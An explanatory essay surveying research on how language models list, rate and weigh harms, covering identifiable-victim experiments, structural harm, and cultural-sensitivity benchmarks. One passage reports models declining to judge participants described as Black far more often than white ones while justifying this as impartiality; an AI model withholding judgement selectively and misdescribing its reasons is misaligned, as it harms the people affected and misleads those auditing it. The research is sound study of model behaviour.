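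The wording of the question would matter. In safety engineering, a "failure mode" is a way a design might fail to do its job. Cords on window blinds have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s, but a blind with a dangerous cord can still go up and down properly, so a question about failures, taken literally, leaves that harm out. For the invented city's fraud-detection software, the same question would cover wrongful flags but leave out harm from the quarterly paperwork, which is part of the plan.

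People's professional roles also affect what they list. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) describes Rao and colleagues' analysis of model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers tended to report technical problems such as limitations and bias, whereas researchers reported risks to governance, society and human agency. GPT-4's neglect of governance would be less unusual among the developers than among the researchers.

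Some harms are rare in both groups' writing. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) reviews how papers at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, discuss language models. Only one of the reviewed papers (0.65%) explicitly discussed environmental harm. If a model left that harm out, a comparison with these papers would not reveal the omission.

### Why ratings can't reveal omissions

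Having a model rate harms is much easier than having it list them, because the answers are numbers. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire about activities covering ethics, money, health and safety, recreation, and social life. One part measures how risky the activities seem, and the other measures how willing the respondent is to do them. The 20 models in the benchmark's main set date from 2022 to 2024.

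The models were far more concerned than people about moral risks and risks to health and safety. They also rated recreational activities such as extreme sports as very risky, but often showed less caution than people when the question was whether to take part. (The benchmark treats higher ratings of risk as more rational, so a model that called everything extremely dangerous would do well on that part.)

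The questionnaire supplied every activity, so no model had to think of one, and the results don't show whether models would put health and moral harms at the top of their own lists. The stronger models in this benchmark were less prone than people to most errors of judgement, but those tests, including one based on Lichtenstein and colleagues' work on causes of death, also supplied the cases.

Studies differ on how closely models' risk ratings match those of human experts. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that five models gave lower risk scores than human professionals on 18 questions about computer security. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models estimated probabilities for the separate parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.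 Their estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average and never more than 15% away.

The close agreement in the ransomware study is useful to someone who wants quick estimates, but the researchers chose in advance which parts of the attack to include. If they had overlooked one, the models' and experts' estimates could all have matched and still left that part out.

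## Do models favour a vivid victim over many unnamed ones?

The identifiable victim effect is small in people, and a preregistered attempt to repeat the original experiments did not find it. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested for it in 16 language models from nine companies, using ten experiments and 51,955 usable answers. In the basic version, Raiyan told a model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars. The prompt then described either one child, such as Rokia, the seven-year-old from Mali in the original study, or food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries.

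### A named child or millions of people

On average, the named child received $4.06 and the statistical group $3.79, an effect of *d* = 0.22. Raiyan notes that this is about twice the average effect in people, but the models differed greatly. These are 11 of the 16 models.

| Model | Named child | Statistical group | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
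| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, before tuning | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
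| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

The last column can mislead, because *d* divides the difference by how much a model's answers vary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the group only five cents more, but its answers varied so little that *d* comes to −0.30. The same problem affects Raiyan's main evidence that instruction tuning strengthens the effect. Tuning almost tripled *d* for Llama 3 70B, but the difference in dollars hardly changed. Raiyan also warns that the tuned and untuned versions may differ in other ways.

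The $5 limit hides some preferences. The tuned Llama 3 70B always gave the named child the maximum, so it might have favoured the child by more if the limit had been higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the tuned Llama 3 8B gave $5 to everyone, so we can't tell whom they would favour if money were short.

Some results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature zero, GPT-5.2 favoured the named child by 40 cents, but at 0.7 it favoured the group by a dollar. GPT-OSS-120B went from favouring the group by 40 cents to favouring the child by $2.20. Kimi K2.5 showed the largest effect, but that result is based on only 35 answers.

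The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At the higher temperature, 13 models gave about 50 whole-dollar answers in each condition, and all 26 of their averages are multiples of 20 cents. The averages would not be so round if the answers varied from run to run. The models seem to have given the same answer every time they read the same text. There were five texts about children and five about groups, so each average reflects about five separate answers instead of 50.

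The comparison with people is also uncertain. Raiyan's breakdown of this experiment by temperature gives a *d* of 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7, which produced three quarters of the answers. Weighted by number of answers, these average about 0.13, close to the human figure of 0.10, but the unweighted average of the 16 models' effects is 0.37. All these estimates are positive, so the models favoured the named child overall, but they may not do so more than people.

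### Reasoning, warnings and direct comparison

Another experiment added instructions to think before answering.

| Instruction | Named child | Statistical group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the donation's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

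Generic step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect, but reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed it. This second kind of reasoning worked mainly by raising gifts to the group by 40 cents, without reducing gifts to the named child.

Raiyan suggests that in ordinary reasoning each sentence builds on the sympathy in the one before, but did not analyse the models' reasoning to check. The prompt gives reasons to doubt this. Its generic instruction told models to consider how many people the money could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars, which did little to encourage them to dwell on feelings. The required answer format put the donation before the explanation, so a model chose an amount before writing any reasons unless it reasoned before filling in the form. Models also reacted differently to the generic instruction, and under it GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured the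 group (*d* = −1.10).

Teaching the models about the effect made it larger. Some of them read, before deciding, that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Their gifts to the named child stayed the same, but gifts to the group fell by 18 cents, so the difference grew from 36 to 54 cents. (One of Raiyan's summary tables contradicts these detailed results and shows the effect shrinking.) The human result in *Sympathy and callousness* was nearly the reverse, because the lesson made people give less to Rokia, the named child, and not to the group. Raiyan nevertheless describes the two results as close.

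The models did not lack knowledge of the effect, since they described it correctly about 94.5% of the time when Raiyan asked about it by name. However, the lesson only described how people behave, and all the experiments except the basic one told the models to answer "as a person would". A model could have used the lesson as a guide to playing that part. Role-playing can't be the whole explanation, because an effect of 0.27 remained when the prompt called the preference irrational and told models to put the money where it would do the most good.

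The results suggest that comparing the victims directly makes models favour the named child more, although Raiyan counts direct comparison among the remedies. Models that read about only one cause gave $2.94 to the child, Rokia, or $2.78 to the group, a difference of 16 cents. Models given both causes and $5 to divide gave Rokia $2.47, nearly twice the $1.28 they gave to the fund for millions of others, and kept the rest.

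### More victims, smaller gifts

Raiyan also varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. Models gave an average of $3.29 to a single child and $2.38 to three million, about 28% less. The usual model of psychophysical numbing predicts a weaker effect, in which total concern still rises with the number of victims, but more slowly. However, the number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in gifts, and it had no effect on the gifts from two models, Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B.

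The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of numbers, because the single child had a name and an age while the large groups were anonymous. It's also debatable whether giving less to a larger group is a mistake. $5 buys about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so a donor could sensibly give the same amount in both cases, although Raiyan assumes that a rational donor would give more when more people need help. With a fixed budget of $5, we can't distinguish indifference to numbers from the belief that a small gift does the same good in either case. It would be better to ask how much of a large budget a programme should get if it would save 10, 1,000 or 100,000 lives.

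One comparison varied both the number of children, one or eight, and whether the text described them in detail. When the text described every child fully, one child and eight children received almost the same amount, $3.59 or $3.60. Without any identifying details, a single child received $3.33 and a group of eight $3.13, so the details helped the group more. For these models, a detailed description mattered more than whether there was only one victim, whereas in people, identifying the victims seems to help only when there is one.

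Models can respond to the number of lives at stake when making a decision. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini were more willing to sacrifice some people when that would save more lives, as long as they read the dilemma as text. When they saw it as a picture, the number of lives had almost no influence. A Gemini model was less affected, so the weakness is not common to all models that read images.

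### Which details make a difference?

To find out what makes a victim identifiable to a model, Raiyan added details to a description one at a time. Giving the child's age as seven raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding her sex, her name (Rokia) and her home city (Bamako) then lowered the average to $3.27. A full story about her life and illness raised it back to $3.62.

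A name alone therefore did not help Rokia. Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes a child seem more like a data point than a person. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The initial rise may have a simpler cause. If the shortest description was "a person in need", as in Raiyan's main text (an appendix has "a child"), adding the age also revealed that the victim was a child. The full story, in which Rokia weighs only 28 pounds and may die, may likewise have influenced the models by showing greater need.

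Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, had already noticed this problem in research on people. Identifying a victim usually also gives information about them, and people may respond to that information rather than to the identification itself. Small and Loewenstein therefore varied only whether the victim had been chosen yet. People were more willing to compensate someone who had lost money when the losers had already been chosen than when they were about to be, although they learned nothing personal about anyone.

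Raiyan's basic experiment has no such safeguard. The text about Rokia says a gift will change her life and help to feed and educate her, while the statistical text doesn't describe what a gift would achieve. A model could therefore favour Rokia based only on the expected results.

### A child in Appalachia, Moldova or Mali

In the last experiment, the child was a seriously ill seven-year-old girl whose family could not pay for treatment. Depending on the prompt, she was Emily from rural Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali. Other prompts gave statistics about sick children in the same places.

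Emily received $4.08 on average and Rokia $3.80. When the prompt gave only statistics, the American children received $2.88 and the West African children $2.80. The named child's advantage over the group shrank with distance, from a *d* of 1.26 for the United States to 1.14 for Moldova and 0.99 for Mali. Still, whether the text described one child or gave statistics explained about 40 times as much of the variation in gifts as where the children lived.

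Raiyan attributes the difference between the girls largely to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76. But if all 16 models were weighted equally, the other 15 still favoured Emily by an average of about 18 cents. Raiyan also takes the results as partial evidence that later training has reduced favouritism towards nearby victims. The tuned Llama models provide little support for this, because they gave every child $5 and so could not have shown favouritism.

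The experiment matched the girls' ages but not their condition. Emily weighed 35 pounds and Rokia 28, so the models gave less to the child who seemed worse off. Calling the American child "near" also assumes an American donor, but the prompt's only hint of the donor's nationality was its use of dollars. The prompt told the models to answer as a person would, so they may have been predicting an American's donation rather than expressing their own preference.

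### Do reported feelings explain the gifts?

Raiyan also asked the models to rate their distress and sympathy. Reported distress statistically accounted for about 27% of the effect of identifying the victim on donations, and reported empathy for about 6%. These figures don't show that anything like distress caused the donations, because the models had to state their donation before rating their feelings and could have chosen ratings to fit it. Raiyan acknowledges that it is unclear whether such ratings reflect an inner state or repeat what people would be expected to say.

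Another reason to doubt that a model's reported feelings explain why it gave Rokia $5 is that those reports can change greatly with the layout of the prompt. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When two of the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, a sum ten times as large multiplied the reported feeling by only about 1.5. When the same models rated all the sums in one prompt, it multiplied the feeling by seven to ten. The models' ratings also did not explain their choices between gambles reliably better than the amounts of money did. The study only covered feelings about money, and feelings about victims might work differently.

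### Vivid suffering in moral dilemmas

Raiyan's experiments change several things at once, including the number of victims and what is known about them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied only how vividly the suffering was described, keeping the choice and the number of people the same. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The emotional version adds the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help".

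They tested 22 models on 138 pairs of this kind, asking for 60 answers to each version. For each pair, they calculated

shift = *P*(model breaks the rule, given the vivid version) − *P*(model breaks the rule, given the plain version)

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the plain version and 24 of 60 to the vivid one, the shift is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

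Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the suffering was described vividly. On the dilemmas that had every kind of variation, the average shift ranged from 4 points for Meta's models to 8 for OpenAI's. Spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule had a larger effect on most models. Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether letting models reason first changed the results, and it made little difference in the two they tested, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. This is another reason not to generalise from Raiyan's result about step-by-step reasoning.

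Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Vivid suffering moved them by 10.5 points and explicit benefits by 8.3, whereas explicit benefits moved most models more. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap widely, and the researchers told participants to go with their gut feeling. Most participants were young Europeans.

Emotional details tended to shift models' and people's answers on different dilemmas. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation between a model's shifts and people's must be about 0.45 to stand out clearly from chance, and only 2 of the 22 models reached that for emotional details. In a dilemma about banning a social media user to prevent harm, some models reversed their decision when the text mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety. In dilemmas about assisted death, vivid descriptions of agony shifted people's answers but not those of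 most models, perhaps because of the models' safety training.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models tended to judge an act more acceptable when the context involved positive emotions and less acceptable when it involved negative ones. Human annotators did not follow this simple pattern, and the size of their reactions to compassion varied widely between annotators.

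The extra text may partly explain the shifts in Sauter and Schirmer's study. Their emotional versions were about a third longer than the plain ones, and they did not test the effect of adding morally irrelevant words. Even if vivid suffering caused the whole shift of 4 to 8 points, it changed only a minority of answers.

### From helping victims to listing them

All these experiments described the victims to the models, so they show how models weigh vividness but only suggest which harms a model would list unprompted. Results can differ even between two tasks that both supply the facts. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged people's moral responsibility much as humans do, but refused to act on those judgements when allocating scarce medical care. Similarly, a model could give Rokia the full $5 and never mention a suffering individual when listing what could go wrong with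 a plan.

A test of listing would have to make a harm more or less vivid without naming it. Take a public swimming pool. In one version of the plan, an old chlorine tank is likely to leak once in ten years and send 20 swimmers to hospital on the same afternoon. In the other, weak ventilation is likely to send two swimmers a year to hospital with the same breathing trouble. Over ten years, both versions harm 20 people equally badly. The test could work like this:

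1. Write several dozen such pairs. Describe the tank or the ventilation to the model, but don't mention injuries.
2. Use cued elicitation to check what the model knows. In separate conversations, name the harm and ask how many people it would affect and how badly. Keep the pairs that the model rates about equally.
3. Use open elicitation in new conversations. Ask what could go wrong with each plan, once for three items and once for a list of any length. Vary the wording, because repeating identical text may add very little evidence.
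4. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test record whether the harm appears in each list, and how early.

Suppose the leak appears in 80% of the three-item lists and the ventilation problem in 50%. Vividness would then affect salience, since the model rated the two harms alike when asked about them directly. If the difference disappeared in the longer lists, the model would be thinking of the diffuse ventilation harm but placing it lower down.

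Identification needs its own test, because a moving story about a victim would reveal the harm to the model. Small and Loewenstein's method doesn't need such a story. Suppose the city with the fraud-detection software plans to suspend one claim at random to check its procedures. In one version, it has already drawn claim number 4,117, and in the other, it will draw a number next week. Neither version describes the claimant. If the model lists harm to the claimant more often when the city has already drawn the number, identification alone makes the model more likely to list a harm.

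## Do models overlook harms that no single person commits?

Every experiment on identifiable victims gave the models someone to help. A structural harm has no single wrongdoer and may have no obvious victim. Theories of how people recognise harm suggest such harms are easy to leave off a list, but the evidence on models is mixed.

### Harm without a wrongdoer

Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence as whatever keeps people worse off than they could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence, but one in the eighteenth century probably was not, because nobody could have prevented it. He called violence personal if someone commits it and structural if nobody does. When one husband beats his wife, the violence is personal, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, it is structural.

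Galtung thought personal violence was easier to put into words than structural violence because it fits the simplest kind of sentence, in which a subject acts on an object. He feared that moral systems concerned with intentions were "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose", though he also warned against attending only to structures. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady later criticized his concept of structural violence, and *Structural Violence* defends it. Someone listing harms can include poverty if it leaves people worse off than they need to be, whether or not it counts as violence.

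In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) defines structural injustice as what happens when many people and institutions, pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others more power or wealth. Her main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from a US importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Garment workers' wages are often far below the legal minimum and often make up less than 6% of the retail price.

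No single person is responsible for the workers' low pay. The retailer doesn't employ them, and the small factories that do are often close to insolvency, so an owner who raised wages might lose the next order. The harm also has no particular date, because the low pay continues week after week. The victims are hard to count, since many workers have no formal contract and employers keep poor records of their hours, or none.

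Young also describes ordinary wrongdoers in sweatshops, such as bosses who harass women and threaten or beat workers who try to organise. But a kinder manager would not change the price the retailer pays, so most of the problem of low pay would remain. Young therefore separates blame for a harm from responsibility for putting it right. She assigns that responsibility to everyone who contributes to the process. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees that structural injustice requires a new idea of responsibility but rejects several assumptions behind her distinction.

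Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, focuses more on time. Slow violence is destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, so people usually don't regard it as violence. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and women there gave birth to babies with fatal deformities well into the 1980s. The tests had a known culprit and exact dates, so slow violence, though always diffuse, is not always structural.

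A single disaster can cause both fast and slow harm. HVL's *Rob Nixon*, a Norwegian university's summary of Nixon's book, cites the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and left pollution that will affect residents for decades. A list of risks could easily include the leak and omit the pollution. Residents would be less likely to omit it. Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) reports Thom Davies's reply to Nixon that the people who suffer slow violence usually notice it.

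### Why people look for a culprit

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that people judge acts by comparing them to a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. The more closely an act fits the template, the worse it seems. For example, people who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" automatically judge that the man did something immoral, even though *gish* isn't a real word. The sentence has the subject-verb-object structure that Galtung thought made personal violence easy to express.

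The template is flexible, since a company can be the agent and future generations can be the patient. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the theory as equations and works out what happens when a harm has many causes or victims. People merge the causes into one group agent and the victims into one group patient. If *n* people share the action, each one's apparent intention shrinks:

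*A*(individual) = *A*(group) / *n*

The apparent vulnerability of each victim shrinks in the same way. In the simplest version of the theory, an act's wrongness is proportional to the agent's intention multiplied by the victim's vulnerability and the strength of the causal link. If ten firms together underpay 1,000 workers, one firm's treatment of one worker seems only a ten-thousandth as wrong as the whole group's treatment of all the workers. The exact figure means little because Varshney translates the theory into mathematics without testing it.

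The theory suggests that people often reduce a structural harm to a story with one culprit, such as a chief executive. A list of risks for the city's fraud-detection software might attribute an eviction to a careless caseworker, even though the automatic suspension of payments would have caused it anyway. When people find no culprit, as in a stock market crash, they feel less outrage. Harms that cause little outrage plausibly also come to mind less often, but that is a further inference, and a theory about people may not apply to models. Some psychologists think the theory reduces too much of morality to harm, and a critique from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, raises the question of whether its claims are too good to be true.

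### Do models leave structural harms out?

GPT-4 named governance harms far less often than the news did, which is the best evidence that models overlook harms no single person commits. But it named economic harms more often than the news did, and these include job losses from automation, which usually result from many employers' decisions. GPT-4 therefore seems to have neglected one kind of structural harm but not another.

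*MCBench* (2026), a safety test for models that process sound and video, provides weaker evidence that models overlook harms no single person commits. Even when the prompt stated which conditions to check, three models judged social and illegal harms correctly only 57% to 64% of the time. Stating the conditions helped most with physical harm and property damage. But a single person can commit a social harm, and the test measured whether models recognise a harm they are shown, rather than whether they list it unprompted.

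Other findings suggest that models should mention structural harms readily, although a model can mention the groups involved without identifying the rule that causes the harm. Models endorse egalitarian statements, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites several studies in which they lean politically left. Research by Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Kurt Gray, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), found that liberals tend to see vulnerability as a property of groups, while conservatives see it as more individual. A left-leaning model might therefore mention marginalised groups often. But dividing the world into oppressors and victims still fits the dyadic template, with groups in place of individuals.

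Models' explanations of inequality can also change easily. Graham and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning but factually defensible answers about economics. When they then asked for its views on Black people, the model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not to continuing discrimination. For another experiment, they had Claude Opus 4 write workplace advice that recast individual concerns in systemic terms. Because the task called for systemic explanations, it shows that Claude can produce them but not whether it would do so unprompted.

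### Individual and collective explanations

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, an American model, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese one, explain behaviour. Each model read about an employee who kept arriving late, then rated ten possible reasons. The researchers combined the ratings into an individual score and a collective score, each from 1 to 7. They ran each model 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

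| | Individual score | Collective score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.81 | 1.86 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| English prompts | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |
| Chinese prompts | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |

Both models rated individual reasons higher than collective ones in both languages. Chinese prompts reduced the difference slightly, which matches earlier findings that East Asians favour collective explanations more than North Americans do. For individual reasons, only ERNIE's ratings changed reliably with the language.

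These results only weakly support the idea that models prefer individual causes. Asking why one person is late invites reasons about that person, and a different set of ten reasons might have produced a different gap. Hu and colleagues compared the direction of the differences with research on people, but not the size of the gap, so the models may not favour individual causes any more than people do. The task also supplied every reason, so it measured how models rank reasons they are given, not which reasons they mention unprompted.

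*Talent or Luck?* (2025) tested how models explain success and failure. The models tended to attribute one person's success to internal causes, such as effort or ability, and failure to external ones. When the scenario included a second person, all the models attributed more of the failure to internal causes. But an external cause isn't necessarily structural. A hard exam and a school that can't afford a science teacher are both external causes that may lead a pupil to fail, but only the lack of a teacher is structural.

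Tests of blame leave models even less room to name institutional causes of harm. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) put 7,639 questions to 32 models. The models agreed only partly with human experts, and larger models agreed more. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that people are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the cleaners but chooses that building, and the soldier, who also knows, carries out the order. The questions ask how responsible or blameworthy each of the three is, so no model could answer that the army should have had a rule about checking buildings before firing.

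The researchers considered five factors in such judgements: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. In the clothing trade, the shopper, the retailer and the factory owner might all score low on several factors. A model could therefore judge each of them correctly without reporting that anything was wrong.

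Research on illness has a similar focus. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* builds on a theory that links people's moral reactions to how much someone could have controlled an outcome. The paper examines the patient's responsibility, but not the responsibility of a landlord who leaves a flat damp or a government that closes a clinic.

No one appears to have asked models an open question about why people are poor, ill or in prison and counted the structural explanations. Nor does anyone seem to have scored models' impact assessments by whether a harm falls on a person, a group, an institution or the environment. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) defines an impact as an effect on "individuals, organizations, communities, or society", but it sorts harms in the news by type, such as legal or environmental. Scoring by who or what is harmed would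 only partly fill the gap, because whether a harm is structural depends on its cause.

### Naming a category or describing a mechanism

A model can write that the city's software "could perpetuate societal bias" without identifying anything the city could change. The phrase names a category of harm, but to describe a mechanism, the model would have to state who loses what and through which rule.

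In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism with no obvious wrongdoer. They had models from OpenAI and Anthropic play a game in which another participant draws a coloured chip and reports its colour, and the model decides how far to trust the report. They varied only the description of the participant.

Models often declined to judge the participant and treated the report as no better than a coin toss. How often they did this varied widely with how the participant was described. One model, under the settings that produced the widest gap, declined to judge 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. The models often justified declining as impartiality, for example by stating that they had not used the participant's race. Arnold and colleagues attribute the problem to training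 meant to prevent discrimination.

Let π be the share of cases in which a model declines, and *d* the average trust when it does judge. Overall trust is then

(1 − π) × *d* + π × 0.5

Suppose *d* is 0.70 for both groups. With the rates above, overall trust is 0.54 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.5, or about 0.61, for Black participants and about 0.68 for white participants. An audit that excluded the cases where the model declined to judge would find 0.70 for both groups. In the actual experiment, models trusted Black participants slightly more when they judged them, which hid the problem further.

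Listing "the model may be racially biased" as a risk here would be accurate, but it could lead to the wrong remedy. When the researchers told models to treat the description as irrelevant, the models declined to judge most participants. The researchers succeeded by scoring the models' trust over twelve rounds and revealing after each round whether the report was true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five setups they tested this way.

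### A rule for coding lists

To separate categories from mechanisms, coders can ask four questions about each item in a model's list:

1. Who is worse off? "Society" and "vulnerable groups" are too vague to count.
2. What do they lose?
3. Through which rule, practice or act do they lose it? *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) gives policies, laws and social norms as examples of structures.
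4. Would the harm still happen if everyone involved meant well and followed the rules?

An item only names a category if it answers none of the first three questions, is partial if it answers some, and describes a mechanism if it answers all three. The last question separates structural mechanisms from individual ones. The examples below apply this rule to invented items about the fraud software.

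| Item | What it specifies | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "The system could perpetuate societal bias." | Nothing | Category |
| "Some entitled claimants could lose their benefits." | Who and what | Partial |
| "Claimants with irregular work may miss the quarterly deadline for proving their income and lose their benefits." | Who, what and how | Structural mechanism |
| "An investigator could take bribes from claimants to close flagged cases." | Who, what and how | Individual mechanism |

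The rule rewards detail, and a model might describe a deadline that the city doesn't have, so someone who knows the plan should check that the mechanism is real. All the lists should also have the same length limit, because explaining a mechanism takes more words than naming a category. GPT-4's one-sentence answers left little room for explanation.

Suppose a model mentions bias in 80 of 100 lists but explains how it would arise in only 15 of those. If the researcher only counted topics, the model would seem alert to structural harm, but 65 of the lists would give the city nothing specific to fix. The researcher could ask the model in each of those 65 conversations how the bias would arise. If it gave a sound explanation, it could explain the mechanism but had left it out of the list. If it only repeated that the data might be biased, asking for a longer list probably wouldn't help.

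## Whose countries and languages drop out of the list?

How a harm comes about depends on each country's rules and institutions, so a model's list of risks written from the wrong country's point of view can fail its reader.

A model's list of risks can omit harms that exist only in some places. Under South Korea's *jeonse* system, tenants give their landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Fraudsters forge property records to hide earlier mortgages and then take the money. Someone who has rented only in Ohio would not think to warn about this fraud.

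A list can also describe a common harm in a form the reader never encounters. Scammers impersonate banks nearly everywhere, but a warning about suspicious emails is little help to people whose bank contacts them through a messaging app.

A list can describe harms that depend on institutions the reader doesn't have. Suppose a rural clinic whose patients have no insurance wants to record diagnoses digitally. A model might warn that insurers could raise the patients' premiums, but the patients may have more to fear from a clerk who tells their neighbours. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) reports gaps in AI systems' understanding of local laws and health information, and describes this as a particularly sensitive problem in Africa.

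A researcher who only counted topics would notice that deposit fraud was missing. But they would count the email warning as covering fraud and the insurance warning as covering privacy, although neither would help the reader.

### Noticing what the user didn't ask about

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a culturally sensitive detail in an ordinary request. In one scenario, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing that they plan to throw bread away, which many people there find disrespectful. The user doesn't ask whether anything is wrong with the plan.

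The researchers covered ten countries, with 20 sensitivities per country and five scenarios for each. A model with web search proposed the sensitivities and another model wrote the scenarios. Two native speakers from each country then ranked the results and chose the best. The score is

cultural sensitivity rate = 100 × (relevant answers that flag the problem) / (all relevant answers)

An answer is relevant if it engages with the scenario, so misunderstanding the request neither raises nor lowers a model's score. GPT-5.2 scored the answers and agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of a sample of 350.

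Choi and colleagues tested 37 models. Ten were frontier models, the most capable general models at the time, and they answered the scenarios for every country. The other 27 were local models. Developers had specialised each of these for one country's language, and it answered only that country's scenarios.

| Country | Average of frontier models | Best frontier model | Best local model |
|---|---|---|---|
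| United States | 69.5% | 90.0% | none tested |
| South Korea | 59.8% | 89.0% | 30.0% |
| Indonesia | 52.9% | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| Germany | 51.6% | 72.0% | 2.0% |
| Japan | 51.5% | 81.0% | 13.1% |
| Spain | 47.2% | 73.0% | 2.0% |
| France | 46.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 44.1% | 81.0% | 14.4% |
| Türkiye | 38.5% | 64.0% | 1.8% |
| India | 37.7% | 63.0% | 7.0% |

Among the frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 76.1% of the problems overall and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 72.7%, but Llama 4 Maverick flagged only 11.5%. On average, the models did best on legal risks, such as laws against insulting a monarch (56.3%), and worst on symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers (31.5%).

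The local models did far worse than the frontier average in every country. Many of them were small, and larger local models did better, but even the eight largest averaged 13.8%. Training a model in a country's language evidently doesn't ensure that it brings up what people there object to.

Choi and colleagues also gave the frontier models short messages that contained little besides the problematic plan. The models recognized an average of 83.2% of the problems in these messages, compared with 49.9% when the same problem was a detail in a larger task. GPT-5.4 (84.9%) and Grok 4.20 (83.9%) scored about the same on the short messages, but in the larger tasks GPT-5.4 flagged 64.4% of the problems and Grok only 25.4%. The models could recognize most of these sensitivities but often failed to mention them. The longer requests also differed in framing, so distraction may not explain the whole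 drop.

Listing harms is harder than this test in one respect, because the user in the test mentions the bread. When an official asks what could go wrong with a plan for a school canteen in Ankara, the model has to think of the bread unprompted.

### Judging messages by their wording

Models can also fail to recognise a harm in the text they are given, depending on the language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that automated moderation judges messages by their vocabulary rather than by what they do. Such a system would silence people whose harmless messages contain suspicious words and fail to protect people from abuse that contains none.

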